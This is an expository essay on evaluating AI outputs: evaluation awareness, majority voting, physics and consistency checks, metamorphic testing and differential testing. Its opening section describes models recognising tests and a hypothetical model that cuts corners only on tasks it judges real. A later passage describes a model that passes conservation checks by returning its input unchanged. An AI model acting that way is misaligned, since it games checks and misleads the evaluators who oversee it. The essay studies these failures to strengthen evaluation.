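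*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that language models' internal activity differs between tests and real use, although nobody explicitly trained them to tell the two apart. It concluded that models may easily identify current tests of deception as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction in all six models it examined, and a simple linear classifier scored above 0.7. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

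Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though it need not. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. The effect on a planted test could be large. Suppose a model cuts corners on 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and never on those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will cut corners on only 1% of tests, and an evaluator who trusts that figure will underestimate the problem tenfold.

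This weakness affects tests that judge the producer by a sample of its work. Checking every output that people will use, as when a proof assistant checks each proof, avoids it because there is no separate test to recognise. Surrogates are also less exposed, because their inputs can be very limited. If a network receives only an ice sheet's thickness and friction, little in its input distinguishes a test from ordinary use, unless the planted fields look unnatural.

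### Does a stable answer mean a correct one?

A convergence test for a language model might repeat the question instead of refining a grid. Self-consistency, a common technique, samples many solutions from one model and returns the most frequent answer. This answer usually stops changing as the number of samples grows, much as a simulation's answer settles on finer grids.

The vote settles on the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model produces it as the number of samples grows. If some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer falls to zero. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 45%, with the rest spread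 over many other answers. A vote over 64 samples is then right less than 10% of the time, and a vote over 400 is almost never right.

More samples remove the randomness in the answer but not the model's bias, just as refining a calculation doesn't correct a program that has 2.1 in place of 2.0. As the number of samples grows, accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling, and more sampling can't raise it.

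Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal. The count of harmed questions includes very small losses, such as a question that the model answers correctly once in 20 attempts and the vote never gets right.

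Strong agreement among samples did not make the vote reliable. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also measured the odds by which Qwen favoured its chosen letter over the next best. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, these odds were typically at least several hundred million to one. Among samples of the same question, they did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

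These were small models without training in extended reasoning, and Llama was barely better than guessing. A stronger model's most common answer would be correct on more questions, so voting would help more often. But the proof applies to any model, and a model's most common answer is most likely to be wrong on questions at the edge of its ability. Those are also the questions where an evaluator of superhuman output most needs help.

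Accuracy can also rise and then fall as votes increase, as it did in work by Chen and colleagues described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites the explanation that more votes improve accuracy on easy questions but reduce it on hard ones. Accuracy on a benchmark that mixes the two can therefore rise at first, because the vote quickly settles the easy questions, and then decline. Two or three measurements during the rise would wrongly suggest that accuracy was converging towards a high score.

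Letting a model reason for longer has a similar limitation. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* notes that further reasoning or verification can correct a wrong answer but can also replace a correct one. If the answer stays the same after twice as much reasoning, it may still be wrong. No theory predicts how much the error should have shrunk, so the evaluator has no equivalent of an order of accuracy to check.

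Extra samples help most when something other than the vote can choose among them. In the example above, the model was right 30% of the time, so ten samples have about a 97% chance of including a correct answer. If the task is to write a formal proof, a proof assistant can pick out a valid one even when most attempts fail. Without such a checker, the correct answer may be among the samples, but the evaluator can't tell which. Even voting is hard to define for research plans, because two plans may differ in wording, detail and substance, and someone has to decide whether they count as the same answer.

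## What do conservation laws and physical symmetries catch in AI predictions?

Checking predictions against the laws of physics can reveal an error that a model makes consistently, which taking more samples can't, because the laws hold whatever the model predicts. The energy, mass and momentum of an isolated system stay constant, and the laws of fluid motion work the same way in a mirror image. A prediction that breaks such a rule is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. These checks apply mainly to outputs like those of a numerical solver. Programs and policy judgements obey no conservation law, although logical and economic consistency relations can sometimes be used in a similar way.

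Conservation and symmetry checks need no reference solution and usually take little computation. Finding the total mass on a grid of a million cells takes about a million multiplications and additions. A symmetry check takes one more run of the model, on a mirrored or rotated input, and a comparison of the two outputs.

### A solver that does nothing

Suppose a solver ignores its equations and returns the initial state at every time step. It conserves mass, momentum and energy exactly, and it passes every symmetry test because a mirrored input comes back mirrored. A model trained only to pass these checks could earn a perfect score by returning its input unchanged.

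Correct totals may determine little of a prediction, as a collision shows. A ball moving at 3 metres per second catches up with an identical ball moving at 1 metre per second in the same direction. If they lose no energy, their speeds afterwards must add up to 4 and the squares of their speeds must add up to 10. Only two answers fit. Either the balls swap speeds, which is correct, or nothing changes, which is the frozen solver's answer. With three balls there are still only two equations, so infinitely many wrong answers pass. A weather forecast contains millions of numbers, and a few correct totals leave almost all of them free to vary.

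Conservation is therefore a necessary condition for a correct answer, and its value as a check depends on which errors would break it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of being right after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

If correct answers always pass and the check catches 95% of the errors a model tends to make, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 20, but a pass leaves those odds unchanged if the check catches none of these errors. Checking the equation's residual would catch the frozen solver, because its output never changes where the equation usually requires some change.

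### Energy in simulated molecules

Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step, and repeating this up to millions of times. Density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Machine-learned interatomic potentials are faster approximations of it. Some predict the total energy and derive the forces from its slope, which guarantees that moving the atoms around a closed path takes no net work. Others predict the forces directly, which is faster but doesn't guarantee this.

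Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, tested whether such models conserve energy over long simulations. They ran 81 simulations of inorganic materials and 7 of organic molecules, each covering 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The test relies on a theorem about the standard method of stepping the atoms forward:

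energy drift ≤ C·Δt² + D·Δtᴺ·T

Here Δt is the time step, T is the simulated time, and N is the number of bounded derivatives the energy function has. The term C·Δt² is a small fluctuation that doesn't grow with time. The other term grows with time, and D is large if the energy changes abruptly as atoms move. If a time step is known to work with density functional theory, steady drift at the same step points to a fault in the learned model.

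Fu and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time in their own model, eSEN. The table gives average errors on held-out data for inorganic materials, in the usual atomic-scale units.

| Version of eSEN | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) | Conserved energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 | 44.0 | Yes |
| Predicts forces directly | 18.7 | 43.6 | No |
| Limits the number of neighbours per atom | 17.3 | 44.1 | No |
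| Has no smooth fade-out at the distance cutoff | 17.6 | 44.7 | No |

These versions get nearly the same scores on the usual accuracy measures but clearly different results on the energy test. When a model limits the number of neighbours it considers, a tiny movement can replace one neighbour with another and make the predicted energy jump. Such jumps hardly affect the average error over separate snapshots, but they matter in a long simulation. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) found the same fault in another model that derived forces from energy. That model conserved energy only after its developers made the choice of neighbours vary smoothly.

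The energy test also matters for properties that chemists want to predict, such as thermal conductivity, which depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy. The abrupt changes that cause drift therefore spoil the conductivity prediction too. In a comparison of 11 models, one that predicted forces directly came second to eSEN at identifying stable materials, scoring 0.815 against 0.831, but its error in thermal conductivity was five times eSEN's.

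Passing the test doesn't make a model accurate. MACE and SevenNet, two other models that derive forces from energy, conserve it well in simulation, but their errors in vibrational entropy were about four times eSEN's. Fu and colleagues claim only that a low error on held-back data is a better guide to accuracy on physical properties among models that pass. They infer that developers working on such models may be able to rely on the held-back error, which is much quicker to measure than the properties.

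*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) compared two versions of one model on simulated water, one of which predicted forces directly. The direct version's force error was about 30% larger. In a simulation that should have stayed near its starting temperature, that version heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond. ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model, heated it ten times faster. ORB is more accurate than MACE by the usual measures, but when Bigi and colleagues used each model to find the resting shapes of small organic molecules, ORB met a strict criterion for success 1% of the time and MACE 94%.

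Two tests of the same law can rank models differently. Bigi and colleagues also moved one water molecule around a closed path and added up the work. Their own direct-force model was off by 132 millielectronvolts and ORB by only 15, although ORB heated the water much faster. A single path samples very few of the possible errors, whereas a long simulation accumulates them over many arrangements of the atoms.

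### Balance and energy in weather forecasts

Weather models are harder to check because the atmosphere gains and loses energy and water, so their totals need not stay constant. Other relations hold only approximately. Away from the equator, for example, large-scale winds are close to geostrophic balance, in which the force from pressure differences cancels the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation. Storms depart from this balance, so a forecast that satisfied it perfectly would be wrong.

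*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's imbalance with that of a reference dataset rather than with zero, and treats trends in water and energy the same way. Only dry air has a target of zero drift, because weather doesn't create or destroy it. The main reference, ERA5, is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional simulation, and it doesn't balance its own water and energy budgets exactly. Like the residual factor in the reward that Cai and colleagues designed, this comparison can show that a model departs from the reference but not that it improves on it.

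Whether a physical check catches a model's errors depends largely on how the model was trained. Many AI weather models learn to minimise squared error, which penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm should be and again where the model put it. The forecast with the lowest expected error is therefore a blurred average of the possible outcomes. If each outcome has the right mass of air, so does the average, and if each is in geostrophic balance, the average is too. But averaging can lose kinetic energy, which depends on the square of the wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to blow east or west at 20 metres per second, its kinetic energy will be 200 joules per kilogram either way, but the average forecast has no wind and no kinetic energy. A blurred forecast can therefore pass mass and balance tests but fail an energy test.

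*On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models*, a 2023 study of the AI model Pangu-Weather, found that the model's winds were too weak and grew weaker the further ahead it forecast. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that most models trained on squared error lose kinetic energy over time. FourCastNet 3, which its developers trained to match the spread of possible outcomes, gains kinetic energy.

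A model can also get the total energy right but put it at the wrong scales. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined how four AI models divide wind energy between large and small weather patterns (the energy spectrum). They ran 50 forecasts per model from one date in June 2021 and compared them with a conventional physics-based system. GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 produced realistic spectra but did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional physics solver with a neural network, reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales, so a spectrum test alone would have favoured the other three models.

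The five-day forecasts may have been good despite these failures. Chen and colleagues describe the models as skilful, and they tested only one starting date and one height in the atmosphere. The failures matter more to users who need the underlying physics to be right, for example to study how small disturbances grow.

### Drugs in altered proteins

Drug designers want to know where a small molecule will sit on a protein. A predicted position, or pose, is physically valid only if its atoms don't overlap and its bonds aren't stretched far beyond their normal lengths. *PoseBusters* (2023) introduced software to check poses for physical validity and reported that AI docking methods failed to produce valid poses or to generalise to unfamiliar proteins.

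Later systems, called co-folding models, predict the protein's shape and the molecule's pose together. AlphaFold3 placed 80.5% of molecules within 2 ångströms of the experimental position on a later version of the PoseBusters test set, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. The same paper notes concerns that test cases had leaked into the training data.

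Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether these models respond correctly when the protein changes. In a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that powers cells, they replaced the 11 amino acids that hold ATP in place. The replacements were glycine, the smallest amino acid; phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water; or amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. All four models tested kept ATP in its original place after the glycine change, and most still put it there or nearby after the other two.

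Repeating the changes on 285 protein–molecule pairs gave similar results for AlphaFold3. In its high-confidence predictions, it placed 78% of molecules correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still put between 42% and 52% in the original position, depending on the change. Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because the models look up related proteins in a database, and the search probably returns the same relatives after a few amino acids are changed.

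Overlap and bond-length checks would miss some of these errors. The poses had no obvious clashes after the glycine change because the pocket had become emptier. An evaluator can detect the fault only by comparing the predictions for the original and altered proteins.

Such a comparison also depends on knowing what physics requires. Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with detailed simulations of the molecule entering and leaving the pocket. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% after the glycine change, and never after the other two changes. Because leaving ATP in place may be reasonable after the glycine change, that test is weak evidence against a model, while the other two tests are much stronger evidence.

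Another of their tests shows the opposite problem. They made glucose less able to bind by adding methyl groups one at a time, and credit the model Chai-1 with responding as expected because it no longer predicted bound glucose after the first addition. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time.

### Does the relation apply?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, propose settling this question before running a test. A candidate relation must meet four conditions:

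1. A physical law or a property of the software supports it.
2. The case meets the requirements of the transformation, such as having a symmetrical shape.
3. The boundaries keep their meaning afterwards, and the tester can match the new output to the old one.
4. The tolerance is larger than the error of the measurement itself.

A relation that doesn't apply to the setup being tested may be rejected, postponed, or kept only as a rough stress test. Li and colleagues checked for this when testing neural networks that predict the flow of fluid past a cylinder. Their mirror test flips the channel and checks whether the predicted flow flips too. But the cylinder was 7.2 millimetres off centre, so the flipped mesh didn't match the original and a difference would not have proved a fault. They then built a symmetrical mesh, where the relation did apply, and the networks failed all 18 runs. In one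 run, the mismatch was about 110% of the size of the predicted field, although the same network's typical error on ordinary one-step predictions was 2%. The result shows that the network had not learned the symmetry, but it doesn't show how badly the network would err in normal use, because the new mesh had no cylinder and was unlike the training data.

The gate postponed an absolute test of mass conservation. The fluid is incompressible, so inflow should equal outflow in each cell, but on this coarse mesh even the reference solution appeared to break that rule. Any tolerance tight enough to catch small errors would have caused false alarms. The gate rejected the same rule outright for a second task, air flowing around a wing near the speed of sound, because the air's density varied more than twofold.

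Li and colleagues then inserted ten faults into the prediction software, and their tests caught five. The mass test caught faults at the boundaries and a gross scaling fault. The mirror test caught swapped velocity components and scrambled connections between mesh points. No test caught the fault when the output was multiplied by a constant between 1.1 and 4, although comparing the output with a known answer would have exposed it.

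One fault set the sideways velocity to zero at a chosen share of the mesh points. The tests caught it on all six trained networks when it affected 99% of the points, but on none when it affected every point. The partial fault selected points by their number in the list, so renumbering the mesh changed the output. When the sideways velocity is zero everywhere, renumbering has no effect, and the flow also passes the mirror test. As with the frozen solver, the tests cannot detect a fault that has the symmetries they check for.

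### Invariants built into a model

Developers often respond to a failed check by building the invariant into the model, which can improve its predictions. On organic molecules, deriving forces from energy cut eSEN's force error from 11.0 to 6.4. But if the design guarantees that every answer passes, then P(pass | wrong) is 1, and passing is no evidence that the rest of the answer is right. If a network derives its forces from a smooth energy function, those forces do zero work around a closed path even when the network is untrained. The long-simulation test stays informative for such models because deriving forces from energy doesn't guarantee that the energy function is smooth.

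Li and colleagues trained six Fourier neural operators, which process a field as a combination of waves, on two equations. Shifting the input shifted the output correctly in all 24 tests. The errors were so small that the networks' design probably guarantees this relation. The same networks failed all 24 conservation tests.

A model trained with an invariant in its loss may still break it on new inputs, but passing a check of that invariant becomes less surprising. *FastNet* (2025) describes an AI weather model whose geostrophic winds contained unphysical honeycomb patterns. These winds depend on how steeply pressure changes from place to place, and adding such gradients to the training loss smoothed the winds and improved the energy spectrum. FourCastNet 3's training loss directly rewarded a realistic spectrum, so its good spectrum is weak evidence that it has learned how the atmosphere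 works. The loss did not directly reward the correct transfer of energy between scales, and Chen and colleagues found that the model got this wrong.

Correcting a model's output can hide an error without removing it. Bigi and colleagues rescaled the atoms' velocities at every step so that a direct-force model conserved total energy. The total stayed constant, but the hydrogen and oxygen atoms had different average temperatures, which shouldn't happen in water at equilibrium. In another experiment, they used a similar correction to hold the overall temperature near 300 kelvin. With the ORB model, the average was 301 kelvin, but the hydrogen was at 336 kelvin and the oxygen at 230. Comparing the two elements revealed the error because the correction controlled only the overall temperature.

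## Can consistency checks judge outputs that obey no physical law?

No conservation law governs an election forecast, but the probability that a candidate wins and the probability that she doesn't must add up to 1. This is a metamorphic relation, which in general consists of a condition P on several inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a condition Q on their true answers y₁, …, yₙ, such that

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) holds, whatever the true answers are.

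To test a model f, an evaluator finds inputs that satisfy P and checks whether Q holds for the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). In the election example, P requires the second question to be the negation of the first, and Q requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. If the model answers 70% and 50%, at least one answer is wrong.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, uses a broader definition that lets the tester build the second input from the model's answer to the first. The mirror test for simulated flows is a metamorphic relation that comes from physics. Other metamorphic relations come from logic, the rules of a game or the meaning of a question.

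### Chess, forecasts and court cases

Fluri and colleagues appear to have been the first to propose using such relations to evaluate superhuman models. Their main example was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often its ratings differed when the rules of chess imply they should agree.

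| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Exchange the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

The recommended-move test uses the program's own output to create its second input, which is the position after the recommended move. The two evaluations should match only approximately, because a game becomes slightly more predictable with each move. A small difference may therefore be a false alarm, but a large one can reveal a real blunder. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance because White could force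 mate.

Large failures became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer when the program searched eight times as much. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that cause the largest disagreements, and found up to nine times as many large failures as with random sampling. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore weak evidence about inputs chosen to expose faults.

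For forecasting, they assembled 380 questions, most of them from an existing dataset, with 1,220 variants. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models in 2023, on them all, scored each violation from 0 to 1, and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
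| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals and records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule holds for two related events | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third relation covers questions such as how many people will have climbed Everest by a given year, a number that can't fall over time. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Its strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but paraphrasing violations rose to 17.3%, so improvement on one relation didn't carry over to another.

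The first of two legal tests used a model trained to predict whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. When Fluri and colleagues paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only if the model's estimate was already close to 50%. When they paraphrased the fact to which the model gave most weight, half of the "no violation" predictions changed. The second test gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This rate is lower than the forecasting rates, probably because each record contained only a few facts and the model could apply a simple rule to them.

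### A forecaster who always answers 50%

A forecaster who assigns 50% to every event and 50% to its negation always passes the negation test, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Yet these forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Checking more relations exposes this forecaster, but not every ignorant one. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten relations, and always answering 50% satisfies seven of them. It fails the rule that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a forecaster who treats unrelated events as separate coin tosses, and does the arithmetic correctly, satisfies all ten. So does one who invents a false history of the next decade and assigns 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else.

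Consistency could still be useful evidence if forecasters who contradict themselves less also tend to be more accurate. To test this, Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60p that pays £1 if that party wins. The trader collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1. Their exact measure assumes a more elaborate market and gives more weight to errors near certainty. With a tolerance of 0.01, forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation score 0.010, whereas forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057, although each pair's total is ten points away from 100%.

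They compared this measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Across forecasters built on language models such as GPT-4o, the measure's correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9 for some relations, including the one for conditional probabilities. For others, the measure gave little information about accuracy.

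Although consistency correlated with accuracy, correcting a forecaster's inconsistencies directly did not make its forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions and adjusts its answers until a trader can no longer profit from inconsistencies among them. It became more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but not on others.

Newer models show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches on 1,587 questions. Its answers to a question and its negation had a squared error of 0.047, or a typical discrepancy of about 22 percentage points. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Prompting a language model with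 no training for the task also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

Correcting inconsistent forecasts can do harm, because the inconsistency doesn't show which forecast to change. Suppose a forecaster assigns 90% to an event and 50% to its negation. The nearest consistent pair is 70% and 30%. If the event happens, the correction has improved the second forecast but made the first worse.

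Yuan and colleagues did better by training a model on the outcomes of past questions and giving it both the forecaster's probabilities and its reasoning. This cut the violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy depended on information that the probabilities did not contain.

How inconsistent current models are depends on the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on mutually exclusive outcomes and on chains of implication such as "above $220,000" implying "above $200,000". Those outcomes belong to a single event, which may make consistency easier than when questions are asked separately. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, under which, for example, the chance of rain must equal a weighted average of its chances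 on windy and calm days. Two models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Others had inconsistencies that persisted when the questions were reworded, and further sampling would not remove them.

### Testing an optimisation model through the roles of its numbers

Optimisation has consistency checks backed by mathematical proof. A zero duality gap, for example, confirms that an answer is optimal for the equations given to the solver. But companies increasingly ask language models to write those equations from a written description of the problem. If the model writes the wrong equations, the duality gap can still be zero even though the solver has solved the wrong problem.

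*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests the equations by changing the numbers in them. The written problem gives each number a role: a capacity, a requirement, a rate of use, a cost, a reward or a share of a total. The role determines how the best achievable result may respond when the number changes.

In the farmer's feed problem, x kilograms of one feed at £2 per kilogram and y kilograms of another at £3 must meet a protein requirement, x + y ≥ 4, and a vitamin requirement, x + 3y ≥ 6. The lowest cost is £9. Lowering a requirement, such as the 4 for protein, still allows every mixture that was allowed before, and perhaps more, so it can never raise the lowest cost or make the problem impossible.

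Suppose an AI writes the protein condition the wrong way round, as x + y ≤ 4. The solver returns 2 kilograms of the second feed for £6. The tester lowers the 4 to 1 and solves again. No mixture of at most 1 kilogram contains enough of the vitamin, so the solver finds no solution. In a correct model, easing a requirement cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable, so the tester has proved that this model is wrong without knowing that the right answer was £9. Lowering the 4 only to 3 would have missed the error, because the faulty model would still return £6.

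Duality gives a second test. If the protein requirement is p, the multipliers used earlier, 1.5 and 0.5, give a lower bound of 1.5p + 3 on the cost of any mixture. Other multipliers give lower bounds of 6 and 2p. The lowest cost equals the highest of these bounds, so its graph is made of straight lines and can only bend upwards as p increases. The cost at p = 4 therefore can't exceed the average of the costs at p = 0 and p = 8. In the correct model, the cost at p = 4 is £9, which is below £11, the average of £6 and £16. This inequality can fail when quantities must be whole numbers, so Li and Hai drop that restriction before running the test.

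Other tests in their battery use extreme values or symmetry. Making an activity enormously expensive must give the same result as forbidding it, if the problem can be solved without that activity. In a problem that contains only costs, setting every requirement to zero must reduce the total cost to zero. If two products play identical parts in the problem, swapping all their numbers must leave the best result unchanged.

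An earlier method multiplies a capacity by 0.001 and flags the model if the result changes by less than 5%, assuming the model left the capacity out. This causes false alarms whenever capacity is plentiful. If a warehouse must ship at least one crate and can ship 2,000, it can still ship two after the change, so the cost stays the same and the method flags a correct model. Li and Hai set the capacity to zero instead. The correct model then has no solution, while a model that omits the capacity still returns a plan. They first solve a trusted reference model with the same change to confirm that the problem should have no solution.

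On 326 correct models, the battery raised no false alarms, while the threshold method had a false alarm rate of 54.9%. Li and Hai then made 6,947 faulty models, each with one inserted error. The battery detected 56.1% of the core formulation errors, such as reversed or omitted constraints. It detected 70.0% of the errors in a different set of 1,515 faulty models, for which Li and Hai had certified the preconditions of a relevant test. Where they could not certify the preconditions, it detected 23.5%.

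The threshold method caught more errors of some kinds than the battery did. For example, it caught 86.8% of omitted constraints, while the battery caught 42.9%. But the threshold method flags correct models so often that a flag multiplies the odds of an omission by only about 1.6. The battery also detected 40.4% of the 1,321 faulty models that returned the right value for the original numbers, which an answer key would miss.

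### Blind sets

Li and Hai also proved that their tests cannot detect certain errors. One is doubling every cost, which is harmless because the cheapest plan remains the cheapest. Another is adding an unwanted constraint that doesn't limit the answer on any input tested. Suppose the AI adds a rule that the farmer may buy at most 50 kilograms of feed. If the farmer needs less than that in every test, the faulty model behaves exactly like the correct one, but it will fail when the farmer buys more animals and needs more than 50 kilograms. The tests detected none of the inserted errors of either kind.

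An error in the units of a single number is also hard to detect. If the AI consistently uses ten times the stated protein requirement, the cost still rises with the requirement, and the graph of cost against requirement still curves in the expected direction. Only the swap test, which exchanges interchangeable products, can reliably expose such an error. The battery detected 38.8% of these errors, nearly all through that test.

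The same limit applies to any set of relations. Checking them misses every wrong answer that satisfies all of them on the inputs tested. Adding relations can rule out more wrong answers, but it rules out every wrong answer only if the relations together determine the right ones.

Suppose an AI writes a program for the sine function and a tester checks three relations: sin(−x) = −sin x, sin(π − x) = sin x, and sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. A program that always returns 0 passes the first two and fails the third, but a program that returns sin 3x passes all three for every x. Comparing its output with one known value reveals the error, because the sine of π/6 is 0.5 and this program returns 1.

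Blind sets can be large in practice. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three language models. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and judging whether a text was positive or negative. They also had labelled answers, so they could count the wrong answers that the relations missed.

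| | Relation held | Relation failed |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the label | about 53% | about 11% |
| First answer did not match | about 27% | about 10% |

A typical relation therefore missed about 73% of the wrong answers and held for about 83% of the right ones. By Bayes' rule, one pass multiplied the odds that the answer was right by only about 1.1. This is a rough average, and it counts some acceptable answers as wrong because some questions had several correct answers but only one label. Passing many relations would be stronger evidence if they missed different errors, but an answer built on one misunderstanding may satisfy them all.

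### Where do valid relations come from?

For code, relations often follow from what the program is supposed to do. Shuffling a list should not change its sorted version, and decompressing a compressed file should restore the original. A tester can prove such relations from the specification, but if the specification is wrong, the relations may be wrong too.

Probability theory supplies relations between forecasts, but someone must still decide whether two questions describe the same event. "Will she win the election?" and "Will she take office?" differ if she might die after winning but before taking office. Forecasts can also influence events. A prediction that a bank will fail may cause the withdrawals that bring it down, and a prediction that it will survive may keep it open. Each prediction could be correct if published, so the probabilities of failure and survival need not sum to one.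 Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not handle such cases.

Consistency checks on legal outputs rest on principles that people may dispute, and small changes in wording can matter. Replacing "the police stopped him" with "the police detained him" may look like a paraphrase, but it can change which rules apply. For plans, a larger budget should never make the best available plan worse. An evaluator can check this for a delivery schedule with a stated cost, but for a national health strategy there is no agreed score for comparing the plans produced under the two budgets.

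Finding relations by hand takes expertise, so researchers have begun asking language models to propose them from documents and source code, as Zheng and colleagues describe. A proposed relation may be false, which causes false alarms, or true but too weak to detect the errors that matter. If the AI has misunderstood the task, its relations may also contain the same misunderstanding as its answers.

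AI help can introduce errors even when people have chosen the relations. Cho and colleagues used a language model to make the more complex changes to the test inputs, then examined 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were genuine. Faulty changes to the inputs were the most common cause of the false alarms. In one, a change meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", so the new question no longer clearly meant the same thing.

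Li and Hai's guarantee against false alarms likewise depends on knowing the role of each number. Their 0.0% figure came from roles that people had annotated. On one benchmark, when they used an AI to read the roles from the text, the battery flagged 155 of 562 AI-written models that had returned the right value. Li and Hai reviewed all 155 with the help of a language model and found that 119 were faithful to the text. In those cases, the AI had misread a role, for example by treating an amount per unit as a total requirement. Skipping tests where the stated role disagreed with the equations cut the flags from 155 to 13, but also cut the share of wrong models detected from 27.6% to 15.9%.

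Tests derived from the answer under examination miss any constraint that the answer omits, because an omitted constraint generates no test. The battery caught every omitted constraint for which a trusted reference model certified the test, but it caught none when it had only the AI's own equations. In one such case, a bakery had to choose which depots to open, and the correct plan cost $2,760 a week. Li and Hai deleted the rule that a particular depot could ship only if it was open, and only up to its capacity. The cost fell to $2,150, and no test failed.

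## Does agreement between independent solvers mean as much when the solvers are AI models?

Comparing the bakery's faulty program with a second one, written separately from the same description, could reveal the missing depot rule, because the two would return different costs. Scientists call this code-to-code comparison. Software testers call it differential testing when they run many inputs through two or more implementations of one specification and investigate every difference. Both methods require solving the problem in full at least once more, but neither needs a known answer.

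### What an agreed answer is worth

Suppose solvers A and B are each wrong on 10% of problems. The table compares two cases. In the first, their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong values. In the second, when A is wrong, B repeats A's mistake 60% of the time and is right the other 40%.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Same wrong answer | 0.1% | 6% |
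| Different answers | 18.9% | 8% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | about 0.1% | about 6.5% |

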